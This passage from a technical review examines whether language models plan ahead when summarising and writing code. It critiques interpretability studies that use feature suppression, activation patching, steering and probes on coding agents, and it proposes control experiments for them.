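The models dropped topics in a fairly clear order. For clinical trials, even 10-word summaries tended to give the study's focus and the condition being treated. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. This order did not simply follow how common each topic was in the abstracts. Only 26% of the abstracts covered adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently.

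Each model wrote five summaries of every document at every length, and its ranking of the topics hardly changed between runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. But even a baseline that selected content at random scored 0.92, because averaging over a whole collection evens out the choices made in individual documents. A stricter measure compared the individual claims in each summary. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, runs of the same model scored about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents. The models therefore tend to select the same claims each time they summarize a document.

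It is tempting to infer that the model ranks the topics while reading and then writes from the top of its list. But choosing one topic at a time can produce the same summaries. Let $r(t)$ be the importance that the model gives to topic $t$ in a document. A model that plans could pick the $k$ most important topics before writing anything. One that improvises could pick its $j$-th topic only when it gets there:

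$$t_j=\arg\max_{t\notin\{t_1,\ldots,t_{j-1}\}} r(t)$$

Suppose one model chooses the $k$ most important topics before writing, while another picks, at each step, the most important topic it has not yet covered. After $k$ steps, both have covered the same $k$ topics, and both drop the same topics when $k$ is smaller. Agreement between runs doesn't distinguish them either, because both would apply the same ranking every time.

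Planning and improvising could produce different summaries when the important points don't all fit. Suppose the limit is 50 words, the most important point takes 45 to explain, and two slightly less important points take 20 each. A model that improvises may use up its space on the most important point, while one that plans could leave it out and cover the other two. Documents built this way would make a better behavioural test, although a model might also leave out the long point without planning, because it learned from human summaries to avoid such points.

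The researchers also asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with what the models kept in their summaries, with averages from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers conclude that models cannot access their own sense of importance through introspection. This result provides little evidence about planning, because the models rated questions for a type of document in general and did not have to predict what they would write about a particular document. Some models also gave quite different ratings from one run to the next, which limits how strongly their ratings could correlate with their summaries.

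### Finding where a model selects information

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) looks for the parts of GPT-2 that select information. It compares the 124-million-parameter model before and after it was fine-tuned to summarise news articles. After fine-tuning, 62% of the attention heads concentrated on fewer tokens than before. One head in layer 5 began attending to the first sentences of paragraphs, where news articles often put important facts.

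Mishra locates a "summarization circuit" in layers 2, 3 and 5, though he elsewhere gives layers 5 to 8 as the ones that changed most. To test the circuit, he fine-tuned the model again using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on only layers 2, 3 and 5. The summaries scored 0.182 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, compared with 0.148 for standard LoRA and 0.186 for full fine-tuning. But the targeted version also used a different learning rate and batch size, which may explain part of the gain over standard LoRA. Adapting three other layers in the same way would show whether the choice of layers mattered.

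Attention patterns are also weak evidence of what a head does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews work showing that these patterns do not reliably indicate causal importance. Mishra acknowledges that he did not trace causes through the circuit or systematically switch off combinations of neurons.

Even a fully tested circuit would not show planning, because a model that improvises also has to find important information. A head might pick out the cost of a repair just before the model writes about it, then pick out the reopening date one sentence later, without the model having chosen either fact in advance. To show planning, an experimenter would have to establish when the circuit selects the topics. One way would be to disable the selecting heads only after the summary has begun. If the model still covered the same topics, it had probably chosen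 them earlier. If the topics changed, the result would be ambiguous, since the model may need the same heads to retrieve the details of facts it has already chosen.

### Writing the plan down first

Many summarisation systems have the model write an explicit plan. In an early example, *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Narayan, Zhao and colleagues trained the PEGASUS model to write an entity chain before the summary. An entity chain lists the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention, in order.

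In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to summarise scientific papers for lay readers, using plans made of questions. Each question marks a place where the summary should explain something, such as how the cerebellum uses feedback to time a movement. In one version, the same model writes the plan and then the summary, while in the other a separately trained model writes the plan.

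In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Phi-3.5-mini to list a story's main events before summarizing it. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) prompted models, without training them, to extract the 30 most important sentences from a document and base the summary on them, in either one run or two.

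The table shows ROUGE-L, which also takes the order of the shared words into account. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Written plan | Model and source | No written plan | Plan and summary in one run | Plan written separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity chain | PEGASUS, news | 40.98 | 41.80 | – |
| Questions | Mistral-7B, scientific papers (eLife) | 47.68 | 48.27 | 48.64 |
| Story events | Phi-3.5-mini, short stories | 23.36 | 20.15 | – |
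| Important sentences | Qwen3-8B, government reports | 43.08 | 38.75 | 47.20 |

If writing a plan first improves a model's summary, the model may have lacked a complete and accurate plan in its hidden states, since writing down a plan it already had should add little. The improvement could also come from repeating selected material close to the summary, from having more tokens over which to compute, or, for some of these models, from extra training on plans.

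Du and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's own selection of sentences with that of LexRank, an older algorithm that picks central sentences by their similarity to others. When they gave the model LexRank's sentences, its score rose to 46.79, a gain about 90% as large as the one from its own selection. The model evidently benefits from having a shortlist in the prompt, even one it did not choose. When it used its own list, its summaries also grew from 491 to 709 tokens, and the extra length may have helped them match the long human summaries.

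When writing a plan first doesn't improve a summary, the model may already have had the same plan internally, or the written plan may have been bad, so the result isn't good evidence of an unwritten plan either. For the stories, Grenander and colleagues found that the plans contained about as many invented details as the summaries. The model still followed the plans closely, and in a manual check of five stories, about 92% of the plan's events appeared in the summary. The plans were sometimes so long that they left little room for the summary, which probably explains most of the drop in ROUGE-L.

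The researchers then replaced the model's plans with plans from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model. The share of important events in the summaries rose from 43% to 74%, and the share of claims that the story supported rose from 74% to 85%. However, Claude's plans apparently came from the human reference summaries, so the small model had information about what people had chosen to include.

Another result from the same study looks more like evidence of an unwritten plan. One version of Phi-3.5-mini learned to write plans and summaries as separate tasks, so it had no written plan to follow when it wrote a summary. About 72% of the events in its plans still appeared in its summaries. The model may form the same plan internally each time, or the same events may just stand out whenever it processes the story, as with the stable ranking of topics. Comparing the summaries with plans that another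 model wrote for the same stories would help distinguish these explanations. If those plans matched the summaries equally well, the overlap would be better explained by the stories than by any plan in Phi-3.5-mini.

Editing a written plan can show that it guides the summary. When Liu and colleagues deleted the questions that called for one type of explanation, that type's share of the summaries of science news papers fell from 7.1% to 1.7%. Narayan and colleagues removed entities from the chain if they did not appear in the article. In one example, the model had written that the football club Walsall signed "Liam Leahy" on a two-year deal, but neither the first name nor the "two" was in the article. After the researchers removed both from the chain, the model wrote only "Leahy", but it also said that he came on a free transfer, which was not in the plan either. These edits show that a model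 can use a plan in its context, but not that it creates a similar plan in its hidden states when nobody asks for one.

Narayan and colleagues also compared writing one chain for the whole summary with writing a separate chain before each sentence. The whole-summary chain gave better summaries and a more accurate order of entities. This suggests that PEGASUS benefited from choosing the later entities early, so it may not have already fully chosen them in its hidden states. But the sentence-by-sentence format also interrupts the summary with lists, which could make it harder to write well.

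Ryu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, compare what they call implicit and explicit self-planning, but neither tests the model's hidden states. The summary had to meet several requirements, such as a given length and topic, and the plan was the order in which to address them. In the implicit version, they told the model to think step by step about that order without writing a separate plan. In the explicit version, the model wrote the order down and revised a first draft accordingly.

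Implicit and explicit planning both made Llama-3.3-70B worse at reaching the required length. On meeting transcripts, its average error was 15.7 words with an ordinary prompt, 27.7 with implicit planning and 28.2 with explicit planning. A search that tried many revisions and kept the one that best met the requirements reduced the error to 7.6 words. Much of that improvement came from having many attempts, since revising in a random order with the same number of attempts reduced the error to 11.2. The model may have missed the length in one attempt because it had no plan for the length, or because it had one and carried it out badly.

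### A patching test for content selection

The experiment below is only a proposal, and its articles, summaries and figures are invented for illustration. It uses two versions of a short article that cover the same topics but differ in which topic matters most.

| | Article | Likely summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost version | Inspectors closed the Mill Road bridge after finding cracks. Repairs will cost nine million pounds, half the town's yearly budget. A detour will add two minutes to bus journeys. | Cracks have closed the Mill Road bridge. Repairs will take half the town's yearly budget. |
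| Bus version | Inspectors closed the Mill Road bridge after finding cracks. Repairs will cost nine thousand pounds, a tiny part of the town's yearly budget. A detour will add fifty minutes to bus journeys. | Cracks have closed the Mill Road bridge. Bus journeys will take fifty minutes longer. |

Both prompts end with the same instruction to summarise the article in two sentences. The experimenter copies the hidden states at the instruction's tokens, at every layer, from the bus version into the cost version. In every run, the experimenter supplies the first sentence of the summary and the model writes the second, so the copied states cannot have an effect merely by changing the opening words.

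If the patched model writes "Bus journeys will take two minutes longer", the patch has changed its choice of topic. The article in the prompt still makes the cost look far more important than the bus journeys, and the figure of two minutes comes from that article. The patched states must therefore have contained something like a decision to mention the buses. They might contain a ranking of the topics rather than a single choice, which would still be an early decision about content.

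If the model writes about the budget, it may have compared the facts only when it reached the second sentence, or it may have stored an early choice somewhere else, such as at the end of the article. If it writes "fifty minutes", the patch has carried over a fact from the other article. But the model might have judged that fact important only when it needed a second sentence, so this outcome would not show that the model chose the fact early.

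*Beyond Scores* provides a convenient way to measure the effect. Adapted to this example, with $X$ as the share of summaries that mention the buses and the two-minute delay counted separately from the fifty-minute one, it is

$$\text{effect}=\frac{X_{\text{patched}}-X_{\text{cost}}}{X_{\text{bus}}-X_{\text{cost}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that the model mentioned the buses as often as it does with the bus version. If the model mentioned the buses in 5% of summaries of the cost version, 95% of summaries of the bus version and 59% of summaries after the patch, the effect would be 0.6. This effect would count as early selection only to the extent that the patched summaries gave the delay as two minutes.

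The experimenter should also repeat the patch at the full stop after the first sentence. If the patch works only there, the model probably chooses the second topic just before writing about it, much as Gemma seemed to take up a new topic at a paragraph break.

In both versions the buses come last, so the patch might transfer only a tendency to use the article's final sentence. To check this, the experimenter could swap the last two sentences of the cost version. If the patched states store a choice of topic, the model should still write about the buses, but if they store a position, it should write about the cost. As a control, patching in states from a reworded cost version should change nothing. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching results depend on the choice of prompts and on how researchers measure behaviour, so the test would need many pairs of articles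 and more than one measure.

The same design could test order. A three-sentence summary would have room for both facts, so researchers could check whether the patch made the model mention the buses before the cost.

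## Does a model plan a function before writing it?

Programs are a good place to look for planning because their parts depend on one another and unit tests can check whether the result works. For example, a comma after the first argument of a function call makes sense only if another argument follows. Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, as it solved short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. They found it in 13 of 60 functions, but they looked for single tokens, and one of the plans they describe can't begin where they say it does. Experiments on newer models come closer to testing whether a model chooses an algorithm before it starts writing.

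### Tracing a later token to an earlier feature

The method works backwards from a finished program. Let $y_n$ be the token the model is about to write and $y_m$ a token it writes later. The researchers look for a sparse feature $f$ that is active at an earlier position $t$, where $t<n<m$, and meets two criteria.

They call the first criterion future-token encoding. An active feature adds a direction $d_f$ to the residual stream. Multiplying that direction by the model's output matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the feature meets the criterion if the later token is among the $K$ highest (ten in the worked examples):

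$$y_m\in\operatorname{top}_K(W_U\,d_f)$$

The second criterion is precursor influence. The researchers subtract the feature's direction from the hidden state at its layer and position,

$$h_t\rightarrow h_t-\alpha\,d_f,\qquad \alpha>0$$

and let the model continue. The feature meets the criterion if this changes $y_n$ and at least one token between it and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output. The model counts as planning if one feature meets both criteria.

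Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and 16,384 features per layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives over 42 million combinations of layer, feature and position (the paper's figure of 4.2 million seems to be a slip). The researchers narrow the search in steps:

1. They find the circuit for the next token, which is the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when all the others are set to zero. It usually contains 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
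2. They keep the features that encode a later token, and group those that share a layer, a position and a later token. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They suppress each group at a range of strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. For the groups that pass, they work backwards to find the earliest feature whose suppression still removes the later token.
5. They label a remaining feature as improvisation if it matters only immediately before the later token.

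The second step is a weak filter. A circuit of 25,000 combinations has 250,000 places in its top-ten lists, so a common token such as "1" will probably turn up in some of them by chance. The researchers found features that met both criteria even though the other nine tokens in the list were unrelated to the task.

Some cases that meet both criteria are still labeled "can't say". In one, Gemma was writing a test for whether every number in a tuple is divisible by `k`. Suppressing features for `for` broke the expression, but the code above already contained a `for`, and the model may only have been attending to that one rather than planning another. In another case, suppressing features for a minus sign produced line after line of quotation marks, which may show only that the intervention was too strong.

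These exclusions are sensible, but they almost prevent the method from detecting a plan for control flow. Words such as `for` and `if` soon appear in a Python program, and after that the method can't count them as planned. The goals it can detect are mostly numbers and names that haven't appeared yet.

### Three functions before and after suppression

In one exercise, Gemma has to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each pair (index 1). When it has written `sorted(marks` and is about to add a comma, features that promote "1" are already active.

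```python
# Normal output
return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])

# With the "1" features suppressed
return sorted(marks)
```

The `key` argument makes Python sort the pairs by their item 1, which is the second item because Python counts from zero. When the "1" features are suppressed, Gemma closes the bracket instead, and the function sorts by subject.

Another exercise asks for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers. Gemma normally uses the closed formula. The researchers suppressed features for the "2" in `(n + 2)` when the model was about to write the first bracket.

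```python
# Normal output
return (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6

# With the "2" features suppressed
return tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1
```

The second version calls itself and adds one each time, so it just returns $n$. For $n=5$ the right answer is 35.

The last of the three exercises is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Gemma normally sorts the digits and joins them, starting from the largest. The researchers suppressed features for "sort" when the model was about to write the first word of the function's body.

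```python
# Normal output
digits.sort()
# ...then joins the digits, largest first

# With the "sort" features suppressed
max_num = 0
for num in digits:
    if num > max_num:  # keeps only the largest digit
        max_num = num
return max_num
```

Given 1, 2 and 3, the normal program returns 321 and the other returns 3.

| Exercise | Token about to be written | Later token | Distance between them | Earliest feature |
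|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by second value | Comma | `1` | 8 tokens | Layer 0, at `sorted` |
| Tetrahedral number | Opening bracket | `2` | About 12 tokens | Layer 0, at "find" in the task description |
| Largest number | `digits` | `sort` | 2 tokens | Layer 17, at the tab before `digits` |

### A plan that starts before the task is known

The task is "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". A plan to use the formula for tetrahedral numbers can't start at "find", because the model has not yet processed the word "tetrahedral". Its state at "find" would be exactly the same if the task were "Write a function to find the smallest prime".

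Suppressing the feature still had an effect because every later token can attend to "find". Subtracting a large vector from part of the instructions may simply have made the model worse at following them. Some feature closer to the formula may well represent the "2", but the researchers describe only the earliest one. Their appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1" instead of "2". That is probably a mistake, because "1" was already in the code above the formula and appears twice in the output after suppression, so "1" would fail their own tests.

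The sorting example is more plausible, but its earliest feature is also in the first layer. At that depth, the state at `sorted` contains little more than the token itself and what one round of attention has brought in from earlier tokens. It could easily contain the word "second" from the task description, but it is much less likely to contain a decision to use a `key` argument. A model that had lost the word "second" would naturally write a plain sort. Removing the word from the description could separate these explanations, because the model would then have to work out the sorting rule from the example inputs and outputs.

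The largest-number example gives the best evidence of the three. The feature is active after the model has processed the whole task, in a layer deep enough to reflect some computation, and suppressing it makes the model write a coherent program that uses a different method. But only a dot separates `digits` from `sort`, so this plan covers barely more than the one-word distance in "an accountant". Nainani and colleagues also didn't use Hanna and Ameisen's controls from the "an accountant" case, freezing the other features and trying random ones, so the "sort" features may raise the score of `digits` directly.

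The method may also have changed because one word changed. Once a function about the largest number begins with `max_num = 0`, a loop that tracks the maximum is an obvious way to continue. A researcher could test this by typing `max_num = 0` into the program, without changing the hidden states, and letting Gemma finish it. If Gemma wrote the same loop, the suppressed features would explain only the first word. The opposite test would suppress the features, type `digits.` and see whether the model still wrote `sort`. The sorting example needs the same kind of test, because a closing bracket ends the statement and leaves no place for a "1".

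### Thirteen planned functions and eleven improvised ones

The researchers ran the pipeline on 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma solved correctly. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They gave the other 36 neither label and do not say how many were "can't say" cases. They also found that Gemma switches between planning and improvisation within a single function, even from one token to the next, so a single label for a whole exercise is a simplification.

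They then gave the 24 labelled exercises to the base model. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones (54%). If the two groups were equally hard for the base model, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). So the labels seem to reflect some real difference between the exercises.

That difference may not be due to planning. Suppressing a feature is most likely to change a token when the model already gave another token nearly the same probability. If the tuned model gave a comma only slightly more probability than a closing bracket, a slightly different model could easily choose the bracket and fail. The planning exercises might therefore just be the ones on which the tuned model gave its chosen token the smallest lead. Comparing exercises with equal leads at the tested token would help to rule this out.

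Nainani and colleagues ran their pipeline on the base model's attempts at the planning exercises and found planning in many of them, though they give no count. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it, and their evidence for the refinement is two failures.

In the tetrahedral exercise, the base model had active features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula $1+2(n-1)$. The researchers call these competing plans. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. This is impressive because an arbitrary disturbance would rarely repair a program. However, the wrong formula needs a minus sign, so the suppression may have worked only by making that sign less likely. Also, any model that assigns high probability to two continuations would probably have active features for both, whether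 or not it plans.

In the largest-number exercise, the base model had features for "max" and never sorted the digits, which the researchers describe as planning for an incorrect target. Suppressing "sort" in the tuned model reproduced the base model's wrong answer, which starts with `max_num`. If the base model's own output started the same way, "max" was the next token when it began the function's body, and would not count as a plan under the researchers' definition, which requires a later token.

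The pipeline found no planning in Gemma's version of the carrot couplet, for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had prepared its rhyme at the line break. Gemma's second line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers checked every word of it and then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. One set of features responded to sounds and another to words about compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". Features for "habit" itself affected the output only at the last word. The wording of the line is consistent with this, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but does not prepare for "habit". Jacopin's failure to change Gemma's rhymes from the line break also suggests that the model does not plan them there.

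The researchers searched only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, and they analysed the tuned model with features trained on the base model. They could therefore have missed a plan that attention heads passed along in the couplet or in the 36 unlabelled exercises.

### Probes and steering for whole programs

A plan for a function should cover more than its next few tokens. It might specify the algorithm, or how the loops and branches fit together. Probes can test for such properties, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reviews several that recover syntax, data flow or control flow from hidden states. But these probes mostly detect properties of code the model has already processed.

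In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) probed Qwen3-4B before it wrote anything. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt at a programming problem would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 problems. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of length was removed from the hidden states. However, the problems came in easy, medium and hard versions, and a probe that recognised only the difficulty might do nearly as well. Di Cicco does not compare the probe with the difficulty labels. Like the correctness probes on exam questions, the result suggests that the model represents something about its chances of success, but it does not show that the model has an outline of the program.

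Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a model represents the effects of code it has not yet written. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The prompt gave five starting grids and the grid that should result from each. As the model wrote each instruction, probes predicted where the robot would be, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would block it.

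| Prediction | One instruction ahead | Two instructions ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Assume that nothing changes | 83.9% | 75.6% |

Two instructions ahead was the only distance at which the probe predicted the robot's state better than a baseline that assumed no change, and the difference was less than two percentage points. The baseline had the advantage of starting from the robot's exact current state, which the probe had to infer. Even so, this is weak evidence that the model looks ahead, and it can't show that the model plans control flow, because the programs had no loops or branches.

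In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered three models towards particular programming languages and libraries. When a prompt named neither Python nor C++, the models almost always wrote Python, but adding the C++ direction switched many programs to C++. Some directions overrode an explicit request for the opposite choice. However, the researchers added the direction at every token, so, as with the steering of length and story events, the change may not reflect a decision made at the start.

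### Choosing between a loop and recursion

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) seem to have run the closest test of whether a model plans an algorithm before writing it, in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. Each prompt described a programming task and ended with the same formatting instruction. After the model had processed the prompt, they stopped it from attending to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the tokens of the formatting instruction.

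The researchers tried this with 26 models on 31 functions in ten programming languages. The models that were best at coding could still write many of the programs, so by the end of the prompt they had stored enough information to write them without the description. The researchers chose three of these models for further tests, two from the Gemma 4 family and one from Qwen3.6. They also tested RWKV-7, a recurrent network that carries everything forward in a fixed-size state.

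They then edited the stored state to change how a function worked, for example from a loop to recursion, in which the function calls itself. Let $\bar Z$ be the average stored state for a given strategy and context, where a context $c$ is a combination of function and language. The edit is

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}_{c}\left[\bar Z(\text{recursion},c)-\bar Z(\text{loop},c)\right]$$

and the average leaves out the context that the researchers want to change. A Java function that sums digits, for instance, would receive an edit computed from other combinations of function and language. An edit counted as successful only if the new program used the intended strategy and passed six unit tests.

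Such edits switched programs between loops and recursion in all four models, but did not work in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. They worked less often when the prompts used to make the edits described the task in different words. An edit made before the first line reorganises the whole function, which is much broader control than suppressing one token.

It is less clear that the stored state contains a plan. The prompts behind the edits asked for recursion or iteration by name, so the edit may transfer an instruction to use recursion rather than a choice the model made. The four functions were also so similar that nearly the same loop would work for each. One added the digits of a number, and the others multiplied them, added their squares or counted the even ones.

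A stricter version would use prompts that leave the strategy open. Suppose the model writes a loop for one task and recursion for another. The researchers could copy the stored state from one run to the other and check whether the function switched to the other run's strategy but still computed what its own prompt specified. They should also supply the same opening lines in both runs, such as returning 0 when the input is 0, which can begin either a loop or a recursive function. Any difference after those lines could not then come from a changed first word.

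One finding suggests that the state contains more than the instruction. Christensen and colleagues took a state from a prompt that asked for recursion in Haskell, a language that has no ordinary loops, and used it to steer one of the Gemma models as it wrote JavaScript. When asked in words for recursion, the model had written a JavaScript function that calls itself. With the Haskell state, it split a number into characters and combined them with `reduce`, in a style common in Haskell. The prompt had not asked for that style, so the model must have added it before writing any code. This is closer to an implicit plan, but the evidence comes from selected examples, and steering from a single language worked only for some pairs of languages.

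Another experiment suggests that the stored state does not specify a program in much detail. The researchers showed the largest Gemma model a finished function and asked it to write the same function in the same language. When the model could attend to the example, it copied it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. When the researchers blocked that attention, it never produced an exact copy, but 31 of the 40 programs were correct. The stored state preserved what the function computes but not its exact wording. The number of exact copies doesn't indicate whether the state also preserved the arrangement of loops and branches, because renaming a single variable makes a copy inexact.

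Blocking the description also forces a model to depend on its stored state, while in normal use it can keep returning to the prompt. Mistral-Small-3.2 seems to rely on the prompt. Edits to its stored state mostly failed when it could attend to the description, and its programs became much worse when it couldn't. Even Gemma-4-31B needed a longer formatting instruction to store more requirements, and it was more likely to lose the ones that mattered less to the computation. It followed all of them when it had the full prompt.

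Whether a model stores the task early may depend on its architecture. Christensen and colleagues trained two small transformers on artificial sequences that imitated functions written in several languages. In one model, each token could attend only to itself and the previous seven tokens, while the other model could attend to the whole text. The two predicted the sequences almost equally well. Edits that set both the function and the language worked in 99% of trials on the model with limited attention, but in only 9% on the model with full attention, which had stored little at the edited positions. The large models that coped best without the description also tend to limit attention in some layers or to use recurrent states. They may store the task because they can't always attend back to it, and a model with full attention may write equally good programs without storing the task early.

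The same researchers also edited what a function computes, for example from the sum of a number's digits to their product. A loop that adds digits starts from 0, but one that multiplies them has to start from 1, or the result will always be 0. To pass the unit tests, a program with such a loop needs both the right starting value and the right operation a few lines later, so this edit would make a precise test of backward planning.

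The model could get both the starting value and the multiplication right from a stored description of the task, without representing the multiplication when it writes the 1. An experimenter could test this by looking for features that promote `*=` just before the model writes the starting value, and suppressing only those. If the 1 then became a 0, but stayed a 1 when the experimenter suppressed random features instead, the model's representation of the later multiplication would have helped to choose the starting value. This would be similar to choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next, but over several lines of code.

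## Do coding agents represent a program before they have written it?

A coding agent is a language model that a control program runs in a loop. At each step the model writes some reasoning and a command, for example to search a file, edit code or run tests, and the control program returns the result. A task can take dozens of steps, so an agent that represented its later edits from early on would be planning much further ahead than a model that prepares for a rhyme. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus report that probes on an agent's hidden states predict the outcome of its edits up to about 25 steps in advance. The probes have some predictive power, but much of it could come from the difficulty of the task and from programs that don't change during those steps.

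### Probes on 22,714 runs

Silva and colleagues ran two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on two sets of real software tasks. SWE-Bench-Verified has 500 tasks in Python, and SWE-Bench-Pro has 731 in several languages. They ran each model up to ten times per task and collected 22,714 runs, with a median length of 52 steps. They saved hidden states from five of each model's 40 layers at every fifth token the model wrote.

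After each edit, they checked the program for four properties, such as whether it passed the task's tests, and used the results to label every token until the next edit. Tokens before the first edit got the original program's labels.

They trained a linear probe for each property and evaluated it by AUC (also called AUROC). Here, AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a hidden state from a moment when the program passed its tests than to one from a moment when it failed. The table shows the AUC at the best layer.

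| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| It passes the task's tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| A test that used to pass now fails | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most probes worked best in the middle layers. The probes for whether a program compiles were an exception, scoring 0.76 and 0.73 at the first layer on SWE-Bench-Pro, close to their best. A hidden state that early in the network is very unlikely to reflect an analysis of the program. It could easily encode the programming language, and programs in some languages probably fail to compile more often than programs in others. When applied to the other benchmark without retraining, these probes scored near chance.

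The probes that predicted whether the program would pass the tests transferred much better. Trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, they scored 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna and 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen at the best layer. They must therefore detect something the two benchmarks have in common.

A probe could beat chance without detecting the state of the program. Every task starts with failing tests, so every hidden state before the first edit has the label "fails", and a probe could exploit this by detecting only whether the agent has edited anything yet. The agent also runs tests as it works, and their results are in its context. Silva and colleagues do not report results for a predictor given only the text of the run, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add.

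### What "25 steps ahead" measures

To test for foresight, Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict from the current hidden state which label would be in effect $k$ steps later, with a separate probe for each $k$ from 0 to 50. The table gives approximate results for Laguna on predicting whether the program would pass its tests. The curves for Qwen have the same shape.

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
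|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The figure of 25 steps marks roughly where the AUC curve stops falling. The probes can still predict beyond that point, and on SWE-Bench-Pro they were clearly above chance at 50 steps. If 25 steps were a horizon in the ordinary sense, the AUC would drop to 0.5 beyond it because the agent would have planned no further.

The falling part of the curve is what we would expect if the probes mostly read the current label. Suppose that an agent takes 55 steps and edits the program only at steps 20 and 45. A probe at step 22 that predicts the label ten steps later is predicting the result of the edit the agent already made at step 20. In this run, 25 of the 45 possible ten-step predictions have no edit between the hidden state and the label. Real runs also have few edits. The median across the whole dataset is two, and about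 40% of Laguna's runs on SWE-Bench-Verified had at most one. As $k$ grows, an edit is more likely to occur between the hidden state and the label, so the current label predicts the later one less well and the AUC drops.

Jin and Rinard's earlier study of robot programs controlled for this with a baseline that predicts no change. Silva and colleagues report no such baseline, although they could compute one from their existing labels.

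The flat part of the curve needs another explanation, since few labels will stay the same over 50 steps of editing. A signal that hardly weakens with distance probably comes from something constant throughout a run, and the task is the obvious candidate. If the hidden states indicate that a task is hard, a probe can predict that the program will still be failing 25 or 50 steps later without any information about the edits in between.

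The researchers capped runs at 100 steps and left out the last 50 steps of every run so that they could compare all distances on the same tokens. The main look-ahead results therefore come only from the first half of long runs, where many agents may not have edited anything yet. This restriction might be why Laguna's AUC at distance zero is higher here than in the first table, though Silva and colleagues attribute the difference only to a different test set. A second analysis, limited to 15 steps ahead, kept nearly all the runs and showed the same decline.

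The study has two safeguards, but neither rules out these explanations. First, the researchers retrained the current-state probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the AUC fell to 0.50, which shows that the probes can't score above chance when the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. But shuffling destroys every connection between hidden states and labels, including those due to difficulty or to an unchanged program, so it can't show which connection the probes used. Second, the researchers put all runs of a task in either the training data or the test data. This prevents a probe from memorising which tasks the agent fails, but the probe could still learn what hard tasks look like in general, or recognise a repository that supplied tasks to both sets.

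Silva and colleagues write that agents have "an idea of the shape of the future programs they will write", but none of the four properties describes a program's shape. Very different programs can pass the same tests, for example, so even perfect predictions of these properties would be little evidence of a planned program. They compare their result with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in which other researchers used probes to decode the planned actions themselves about 50 steps ahead. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to predict which file it will edit next, or whether it will add a new function or change an existing one.

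Such a probe would also have to avoid reading an explicit plan. Coding agents usually write out their reasoning between commands. If an agent wrote at step 10 that the bug was in the date parser, its hidden states at step 15 would contain information about an edit to the date parser at step 30. To find an implicit plan, researchers would need to use only steps before the agent first mentions the file or the fix.

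### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the difficulty explanation, using some of the same data. It examines the ten runs that each model had made on every SWE-Bench-Verified task. Laguna succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 203 of the 500 tasks, and Qwen did so on 174. Successful and failed runs on the same task can be compared without a difference in task difficulty.

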